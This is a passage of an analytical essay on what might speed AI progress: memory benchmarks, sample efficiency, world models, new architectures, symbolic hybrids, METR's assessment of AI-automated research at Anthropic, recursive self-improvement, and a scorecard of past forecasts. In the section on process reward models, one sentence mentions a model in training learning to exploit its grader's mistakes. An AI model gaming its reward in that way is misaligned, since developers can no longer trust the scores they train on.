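| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |
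| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in the prompt | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad that the model edits | 9.4% | $13.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did produce the best result and scored higher in most comparisons, but Mem0 tied with it on GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better on Gemini. Most of these scores are uncertain by three to six points, and GPT-5.4's score with the full history is uncertain by nine.

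Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. On a task about medical studies, no system learned much, apparently because chance correlations misled them.

A gain of 25% does not mean that a perfect learner would do four times better. In another task, agents map the radio channels in use from a series of 90 scans. The scoring counts all 13 channels from the start, but some hardly transmit during the first 30 scans, so even a perfect learner could not get full marks.

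Stored lessons can also make an agent worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on code repair over 12 rounds in which the same kinds of task recurred. With one memory shared across all tasks, the agent did slightly worse on average than one that never updated its memory. When it retrieved only lessons from the same kind of task, it scored 0.055 higher on average than the agent that never updated. Most of the benefit came from keeping irrelevant advice out of the prompt.

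Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTCL* that the order of tasks matters too. Sequences designed so that earlier solutions would be useful later separated good memory designs from bad ones. In sequences not designed this way, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which gives agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, reports that working through them in order generally helped, though the benefit varied widely across models and fields. Memory therefore already provides some continual learning, but users whose work doesn't repeat closely can expect less from it than the best benchmark results suggest.

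### Learning from fewer examples

Sutskever thinks the more basic problem is how much data models need. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would have heard about 160 million by age 15. Chinchilla trained on more than 8,000 times as many tokens. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and would not make the mistakes models make.

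Evolution might explain the difference, because it could have built useful knowledge into the brain. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He concludes that people probably have a better learning method, which a machine could in principle use too.

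This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as spatial reasoning and planning, that evolution did shape. Sutskever himself says another possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

Sutskever expects value functions to help. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how likely the attempt is to succeed. In the training that produced R1, a failed attempt lowers the probability of every token in it, including those written before anything went wrong. If a value function estimates the chance of success at 60% before a step and 20% after it, the training procedure can penalise that step by 0.4 straight away, without penalising the good steps before it. He compares this with chess, where a player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong.

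Patel objected that the value of a half-finished chain of reasoning is hard to learn, since a model may follow a wrong idea for a while and then correct itself. Sutskever thought deep learning could learn it. But he said anything developers can do with a value function, they can do without one, only more slowly. Value functions would therefore make RL more efficient but would not explain why people generalise so much better than models.

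He also compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to one who practises for 100 hours and does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. If he is right, adding more RL tasks will keep raising test scores but help less with work unlike those tasks.

Safe Superintelligence has disclosed little about its method. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that the company had gained access to new hardware. A month later, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) said the company was close to launching a product meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. That sounds more like continual learning than learning from few examples, but the two aims overlap, because a model that adapts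 to one person has very few examples to learn from.

Sutskever argues that his company has enough compute to prove its ideas, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017. But a small experiment could miss a method whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's does. The clearest proof would be a model that matched a leading one after training on a hundredth as much data. A cheaper test would be to give the new model and a leading one the same textbook on a newly invented programming language and compare the programs they wrote.

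### Predicting the physical world

LeCun left Meta to build world models and calls large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an agent's actions. The term is used loosely, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, according to 蒋 (2026) in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*.

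LeCun's approach is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). For a robot, it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers that describes the scene.
2. A predictor takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the numbers for the next image.
3. Training adjusts both parts to bring the prediction closer to the encoder's description of the image that actually followed.
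4. To plan, the software searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the description of a goal image.

A JEPA model doesn't have to generate images of the future, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. Planning is also faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds per action for one JEPA model, compared with about four minutes for a method that generates images.

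The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same description, so developers add a term to the training objective to keep the descriptions varied.

Long plans are difficult because small prediction errors accumulate. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include LeCun and others at AMI, stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a coarse plan, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three. The higher levels retained the robot's location but not the position of its legs.

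More levels did not always help. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. The three-level model did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the training recordings were too short. The researchers also tested a two-level model on videos of real robot arms, but only by comparing its planned movements with what a human operator had done. They have not yet run it on a physical robot.

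An earlier version has controlled one. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers at Meta and several universities gave a robot arm a picture of the desired result and had it pick up an object and put it in place. The single-level planner never succeeded, because it always tried to move directly towards the goal. The two-level planner succeeded in 70% of attempts with a cup and 60% with a box. (French Tech Journal credits what appears to be the same result to AMI.)

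The two-level planner's results are closer to those of robot models built on language models. The best of these, π0.5-DROID, succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box. With 50 attempts per object, the two systems differed by only one attempt on the cup. But the planner used about 77 times less training data, which is the most promising part of the result. The comparison isn't exact, since π0.5-DROID received its goals in words rather than pictures.

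World models are not necessarily an alternative to transformers or scaling. H-JEPA's predictors and the model in World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) are all transformers. The *Atlas* model generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and World Labs says it improves with more training compute.

LeCun's approach would succeed in robotics only if a JEPA could control a physical robot through unfamiliar tasks more reliably than a language-based model trained on the same data. Even that would barely affect the ECI or METR's time horizons, which mostly measure programming and mathematics. To restore fast progress on those measures, a world model would also have to improve reasoning about things it cannot see.

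### Changing the transformer

While at OpenAI, Jerry Tworek expected large-scale RL to be the last step to AGI, possibly by 2025. ITBear's *离开大厂后，两位大模型核心人物押注新架构，探索AGI新可能* reports that he changed his mind because rising test scores did not bring equally reliable real-world performance. He and Rohan Anil, a former pretraining lead for Google's Gemini, have founded Core Automation to develop a new architecture.

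Tworek wants the architecture itself to include a way to learn, so that a model can update itself in use. Anil objects to the transformer's limited depth. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, at most about a hundred, before producing an output. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each new token brings another pass through the layers. A chain of 1,000 tokens in a 100-layer model allows about 100,000 layer steps in sequence. But the model has to write the tokens one at a time, which is slow and expensive. Anil wants a design that reaches the same depth in fewer steps, perhaps by exploring several lines of thought in parallel.

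The two founders have described their aims but no test results. Researchers have, however, compared other designs directly with the transformer. Mamba, for example, reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, as an LSTM does, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text is. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, trained Mamba and transformer models with 8 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, which takes roughly equal compute. The pure Mamba model did worse than the transformer when it had to copy or recall details from its prompt. A hybrid that kept a few of the transformer's attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points, and the researchers estimated that it could generate text up to eight times faster.

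That saving is useful, but an improvement of under three points is not a new source of rapid progress. The comparison also covered only one amount of compute. A replacement for the transformer would need an advantage that held or grew over several tenfold increases in compute.

### Adding symbolic reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to facts and so do not make logical slips. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines the two. A rule-based program derives everything it can from the premises of a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an extra point or line to add to the diagram, and the program tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, the rule-based program solved 14 by itself and 25 with the language model's suggestions.

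The method is hard to extend from geometry to a task such as writing a business plan, because most work lacks exact rules. Programming is an exception, because an agent can write code and have a computer execute it exactly. Leading agents do this routinely, which makes them hybrids in a loose sense.

French Tech Journal reports that Marcus and LeCun have said their criticisms of language models were about a "pure LLM". Their critics can reply that few people now use a model without tools, and Marcus can answer that developers added the tools because he was right. Neither argument helps with forecasting. A better test would compare an agent with ordinary tools to one with a built-in symbolic reasoner, using the same base model and compute, on problems neither developer had seen.

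### Can ordinary language models close the gaps?

The usual objection to all these proposals is that developers can get the same abilities from language models with longer prompts, better memory and more RL. Tworek accepts much of this. He thinks developers can train a transformer to do any task they can describe and collect enough data for, and that its limits are still high. But he thinks such a model will always depend on its developer to keep it up to date.

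This problem is less serious when a company replaces its model every few months, as Anthropic did in 2026, because the model has less need to learn about new software or events by itself. Frequent releases do not help with private knowledge, though. The next public model will not normally include what an agent learned about one company's code or customers, so that information has to come from the prompt or a memory system.

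Results from 2026 support the objection most strongly on learning within a session. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and Asawa and colleagues describe it as a test of how well a model acquires skills within an environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz. The low March scores were therefore not proof that language models needed a new learning method.

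This does not settle Sutskever's argument, because these models still needed trillions of tokens before they could learn a new puzzle quickly. Ordinary methods are closing the gap in how hard it is to teach a finished model something new, but not obviously in the total amount of data needed. For robots, the objection is plausible but less certain, because the language-based model nearly matched the world model with the cup and was far behind it with the box.

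In-context learning is weakest when the learning has to last. Keeping the full history in the prompt gave the best result on Continual Learning Bench, but the test sequences had only tens of problems, and a prompt cannot keep growing for years. Newer models were not clearly better at it either. Claude Opus 4.7, released two months after Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5% with full history, compared with Sonnet's 25.4%. Both models are from early 2026, so running Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same six tasks would be a cheap way to check whether models have since improved.

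## AI systems that do AI research

In 2026, many people at the leading companies expect AI systems to find the next methods. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) quotes a September post in which OpenAI's Noam Brown said that getting models to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. This version of the belief does not depend on any one technique succeeding. If AI speeds up research in general, it could help with continual learning, new architectures and better data.

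Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, only compute would limit the pace of progress.

### When the loop speeds up

At the leading companies, people and models already share the work in a loop:

1. A model writes the code for a change to training, such as a new way to filter data.
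2. It runs experiments on small models and analyses the results.
3. The company uses the changes that worked to train its next model.
4. The next model does the first two steps better.

Each round of research gives the company more capable researchers, which speeds up the next round, but it also uses up the easiest ideas, which makes the next round harder. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger than the second.

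Suppose a company takes six months to double the efficiency of its software. Its AI systems can then do twice as much research on the same chips. The next doubling will take them 4.5 months if it requires 1.5 times as much work as the first, or nine months if it requires three times as much.

| Doubling of efficiency | Each takes 1.5 times the work of the last | Each takes 3 times the work of the last |
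|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.5 months | 9.0 months |
| Third | 3.4 months | 13.5 months |
| Fourth | 2.5 months | 20.3 months |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so some limit that the example leaves out would have to stop them. In the second case, progress slows even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

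A common way to estimate which case applies, given by Davidson, is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The loop accelerates only if the result, *r*, is above 1. It is about 1.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

The example also ignores the chips needed for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling research labour without adding research compute makes software progress only about 1.46 times as fast. If each software doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it would then take about 2% longer, so progress would no longer accelerate. Much of the dispute about recursive self-improvement is therefore about how well extra research labour can substitute for extra experiments.

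A company can gain a lot from automating AI research even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if it then stays at that pace.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To make the estimate, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full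 autonomy.

Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. At the level just below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, meaning that Claude did more than assist.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 26%. First, Claude did the work, investigated it and graded it, so an error in how Claude models judge themselves could affect the whole estimate. Second, the measure counts work that passes a threshold. If many tasks were just below the threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it, and the rise from 1% to 26% would overstate the change in what Claude could do.

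The figure also doesn't convert directly into a speed-up. If the 26% is a share of staff time, and Claude cut that time to zero while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also tripled the speed of the remaining 74%, which people still lead, research would go about four times as fast, with most of the gain coming from that 74%.

Anthropic's code output suggests that this remaining work has sped up a lot. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model tried by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The assumption about concision is especially doubtful,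 because a model can easily write 200 lines where a person would have written 50.

AI research requires deciding what to try as well as writing code. Anthropic tested Claude's ability to make these decisions by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is the most relevant of Anthropic's results to whether AI can find a new method, though choosing the next step in a project is much easier than choosing the project.

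### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the only outside study of this loop, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

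The main measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. METR compared how fast Claude models' scores rose before and after October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had not released.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model | about 1.7 times |
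| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The trend after the break is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

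Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the internal models matter a great deal to this conclusion, because with public models alone one could argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and agreed that a jump alone no longer fits, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. dprkay also thinks that some of the internal points are checkpoints of the same pretrained models as public ones, in which case the graph has fewer independent points than it appears to.

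A jump from a larger model does not repeat every year. If dprkay's version is right, METR's 1.9 combines one large gain of this kind with a smaller, lasting acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it said the details could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the disagreement.

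Because of the redactions, the public evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the public evidence for its cause, and Anthropic's own statements matter more. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

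Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that a model meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic had already met the doubling threshold when it made the filing.

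### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

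Cotra reasons that if AI caused most of a doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive.

**From overall progress to software.** Suppose training compute and software each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share.

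If labour and experiments matter equally, and research compute does not grow any faster, making software progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the speedup.

Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers now need more help to maintain it than they needed to reach it. Cotra's rough guess is about ten times as much.

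Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, close to Cotra's tenfold figure. Their reports are weak confirmation because they cannot observe how long the same work would have taken without AI.

Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more compute for the tests, and part of the credit should go to that compute. This reduces AI's share to less than half. For example, if labour and research compute both increased by the same extra factor, labour would account for 55% of the added software progress in Tadepalli's model. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% would give AI a 44% share.

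METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because a company can use far more compute for experiments without training a larger final model. Davidson assumes that labour has grown faster but compute has not, which is the opposite of Tadepalli's assumption. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing its research compute for each quarter since 2024, but the allocation figures it released in September cover only one week in July.

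The answer affects how far the loop can go. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, AI still indirectly caused the gain. But growth from buying chips depends on the supply of money and chips, which better software cannot quickly increase.

### Did reasoning reach Anthropic late?

nostalgebraist doubts that AI researchers are the main cause at all. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, and they have risen in a roughly straight line since. nostalgebraist asks why this should not be the same speed-up from large-scale RL, arriving later at Anthropic.

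Each company has doubled its pace of improvement only once. If AI systems doing AI research had caused a second doubling, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before its pace doubled, which would explain why it is faster now.

METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account well. It includes OpenAI's models, whose progress had already sped up before October 2025, so the later change looks smaller. Alternatively, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

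The timing fits less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length in February 2025, eight months before the break, so nostalgebraist has to assume that Anthropic scaled up RL long after first using it. This is plausible because OpenAI also made its largest gains after the first o1 preview. But Mowshowitz notes that METR saw Anthropic's internal data on RL and on how much compute each part of training used. METR should have noticed a large late increase in RL compute, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. METR might have found it harder to recognise a gain from better RL tasks or algorithms at similar compute.

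The two explanations predict different results on several measurements.

| Measurement | If reasoning arrived late | If AI research is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute and tasks used for each Claude model | A large increase shortly before the break | No increase large enough to explain the break |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Little change in its rate of decline | A faster decline |
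| Claude's scores during 2027 | A steady rise of about 29 points a year, or less | A rise that keeps getting steeper |
| OpenAI's scores | No second break | A second break as its agents improve |

Data on RL would be the most direct test, but Anthropic has not published it. Techkoll reports that METR sees Anthropic's pretraining loss falling faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Because RL happens after pretraining, it cannot lower this loss, so something besides RL may also have sped up.

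The steady rise since late 2025 slightly favours nostalgebraist's view so far. But a year of data is too little to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve, and Cotra's argument about easy ideas could also explain a straight line, because AI's growing help may just offset the growing difficulty.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that data OpenAI released in November count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so Grendel1209 would expect a similar speed-up at OpenAI if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace.

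A shortage of chips would keep the number of experiments flat, so the flat number may be the clearest public sign of the bottleneck. It could also be flat because fewer experiments are wasted or because experiments are larger. OpenAI's capability scores show no second break, while its pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. AI may have contributed to that faster fall, but gw's explanation, a backlog of human research and unused compute, accounts better for when it began.

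nostalgebraist's reading is a reasonable rival for the cause of the break in 2025. It is less convincing as an account of everything Anthropic has gained since, because it leaves little room for an effect from agents that now lead a quarter of the company's research. The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two, with RL more important at the start and AI research more important now, which is close to METR's own view.

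### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but thinks the loop is far too weak to run away. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The current loop can be pictured as each improvement leading to another one 10% to 20% as large. A gain of 10 points would then lead to one or two more points, and those to a fraction of a point, for a total of between 11 and 12.5 points.

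Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that progress needs exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. He also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but he published his essay in September, before METR's assessment, and that argument is now much weaker. His point about maintaining the pace still stands, and Cotra makes almost the same one. They disagree about whether AI is improving fast enough to speed up progress.

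In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects models to be superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. He thinks companies could automate pretraining research for the current kind of model in two to three years, at least in architecture and data selection. But he does not expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

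His reason is that much of this work has a score that an agent can optimise, such as training speed or cost per answer. But chips have a maximum speed, so he expects companies to make the easy efficiency gains within a few years. If he is right, AI will make existing methods cheaper and easier to refine without inventing what Sutskever says is missing. Good ideas would become more valuable because anyone could test them quickly.

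Lambert's view is compatible with METR's findings, which concern well-specified tasks. Anthropic's test of next steps is some evidence against his view, but he would change his mind more readily if an AI system proposed a new training method that researchers had overlooked and the method worked in a large training run.

Davidson takes a self-sustaining loop more seriously than Naam or Lambert do, but he separates how soon AI will automate research from whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. METR's report moved him strongly towards expecting automation sooner, but only moderately towards expecting continued acceleration, which he still considers uncertain.

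To explain why, Davidson divides the loop into stages. The first, in which more capable models add research labour, is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability scores has recently produced a large increase in labour. He changed his mind less about the next stage, which turns labour into total research effort. If labour alone doubled the pace of progress, that would rule out the view that progress cannot speed up unless compute grows faster too. A shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress later, which he always considered more likely. In the last stage, effort produces better models. If nostalgebraist is right that reasoning made progress easier to achieve, this stage is also stronger than Davidson had thought, which would raise his estimate of the loop's strength too.

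Cotra calculates that a compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year, though she presents this as a naive extrapolation. The result depends on every stage working, and on *r* staying above 1 while the company's supply of chips barely changes.

Some software improvements help more as training compute grows, which is a reason to expect a lower *r*. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a mixture-of-experts design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative in a small training run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. Companies have measured their software gains while training runs were growing. In an explosion driven by software alone, compute would stay nearly constant, so these improvements would contribute much less than they did in the past.

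Davidson replies that frequent measurement keeps the error small. The error arises because software and compute change together. In his earlier example, annual measurement gives an apparent 3.3-fold gain, but the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale this correction is 24%, which would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, so progress would slow instead of accelerating. If the error is proportional to the product of the two changes, measuring every three months reduces the correction to about 7%, which would leave an *r* of 1.2 above 1.

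This is a good answer to the claim that past measurements greatly exaggerate *r*. It also removes most of the problem with the LSTM comparison, because software from two successive quarters will normally share the same basic architecture. It does not help with methods that researchers can discover or test only in very large runs. Davidson concedes that progress might be much slower without growing compute if many of the important algorithms are like this. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as evidence against the problem, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding.

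Davidson asks companies to publish their gains at constant compute so that outsiders can estimate *r* properly. Anthropic or OpenAI could measure these gains at a small scale every quarter, and less often at the size of a leading model to check whether the results change with scale.

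## The record of past predictions and what can be forecast from it

Until companies publish such measurements, earlier forecasts are one of the few checks on claims about the next method. Since 2022, researchers and executives have promoted several candidates. Reasoning models did what their supporters expected, but most of the others did not speed up progress. Over the same period, sceptics have repeatedly said that a general slowdown was about to begin, and so far they have also been wrong.

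### Scoring the forecasts

The table below uses four outcomes. A method *raised the rate of progress* if capability trends became steeper when leading developers adopted it. It *helped without a visible change of rate* if they use it widely but there is no matching upward break in the trends. It was *not adopted at the frontier* if there is no public sign that a leading developer relies on it, though these companies keep much of their training secret. A forecast is marked *too early to say* if its date has not arrived.

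These outcomes describe what a method did, so they apply to forecasts by both optimists and sceptics. Marcus made the earliest of the sceptical forecasts in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). The others come from Sparks's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (2024), the Financial Times' *Four AI predictions for 2025*, and Marcus's *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

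| Speaker and date | Method | Expected effect | Outcome by December 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | Larger deep learning models | Perhaps already near diminishing returns | Helped without a visible change of rate | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Neural networks combined with symbolic systems | Very likely needed for AI we can trust | Not adopted at the frontier | Open, as it has no deadline |
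| AutoGPT's developers, March 2023 | Agents that run GPT-4 in a loop | GPT-4 becomes fully autonomous | Helped without a visible change of rate | Premature |
| Altman, May 2023 | Synthetic data | Soon all data will be synthetic | Helped without a visible change of rate | Partly right |
| Lightman and colleagues, May 2023 | Process reward models | Better reasoning than from grading answers alone | Not adopted at the frontier | Wrong so far |
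| Hassabis, June 2023 | Tree search, as in AlphaGo | Language models learn to plan | Not adopted at the frontier | Wrong so far |
| Gu and Dao, December 2023 | State-space models (Mamba) | Rival the transformer as a general design | Not adopted at the frontier | Wrong so far |
| Nadella, November 2024 | Test-time compute | A new scaling law | Raised the rate of progress | Right |
| Sparks, November 2024 | Larger datasets | Explosive growth may be ending | Helped without a visible change of rate | Wrong |
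| Financial Times, for 2025 | Large models | Momentum fades during 2025 | Helped without a visible change of rate | Wrong |
| Marcus, February 2025 | Test-time compute | Helps for a while, on some problems | Raised the rate of progress | Partly right |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | New pretraining methods | An "avalanche", possibly as soon as 2027 | Too early to say | Open |

Optimists proposed six of these methods before 2025, and only test-time compute raised the rate of progress. Nadella's forecast was also easy to make, because o1 had already been public for two months.

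### Why the other candidates fell short

Synthetic data was the usual proposal for overcoming the shortage of human text. Sparks predicted that models trained on AI output would degrade until they produced nonsense. That has not happened at the leading companies, largely because they select what they train on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the example of R1, for which DeepSeek kept only the best of a model's solutions. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and a program discards every wrong answer, the remaining examples are much better than the model's average work. Most web text has no answer to check, which helps explain why synthetic data has helped reasoning more than pretraining.

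The agents of 2023 were programs such as AutoGPT, which used GPT-4 to break a goal into steps, carry out one step with a tool, read the result and choose the next. They attracted a great deal of attention but usually failed, because GPT-4's errors built up over many steps. Agents became useful after developers had better models and trained them to use tools, so someone judging the idea at the end of 2023 would have scored it as a failure, even though it is now standard.

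State-space models such as Mamba have had more success as a component of hybrids with the transformer than as a replacement for it.

Process reward models grade each step of a chain of reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI showed that such a model was better at picking correct solutions to maths problems from a large set of attempts than a model that graded only the final answer. DeepSeek tried using one to train a reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists this as an unsuccessful attempt. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was right. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to produce in bulk. A model in training also learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished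 answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested.

DeepSeek also tried tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible continuations of a game of Go, without success. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game: a chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, which gives roughly 3 × 10^15 sequences of ten moves, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 sequences of ten tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch at each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. It also depended on a value model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough to keep improving the results. Patel raised this difficulty about value functions with Sutskever.

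DeepSeek warned that its failures did not prove either method incapable of producing good reasoning models. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was also partly right about AlphaGo, because it used RL as well as search, and RL did carry over to language models.

### The sceptics' record

In his 2022 essay, Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns." He cited research in which larger models became more fluent but no more truthful. GPT-4 came out a year later and was clearly better than its predecessors, so the essay was wrong as a near-term forecast. Scott Alexander noted on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that later models no longer had most of the individual flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus replied that the underlying problem remained.

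Marcus has since described the essay in ways that are easier to defend. After the reports of November 2024, he told TIME that AI had finally "hit a wall" and that he had not known when it would. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The claim he made to TIME fits OpenAI's pretraining losses until the end of 2025 but not in 2026, and nobody has yet tested the claim about AGI.

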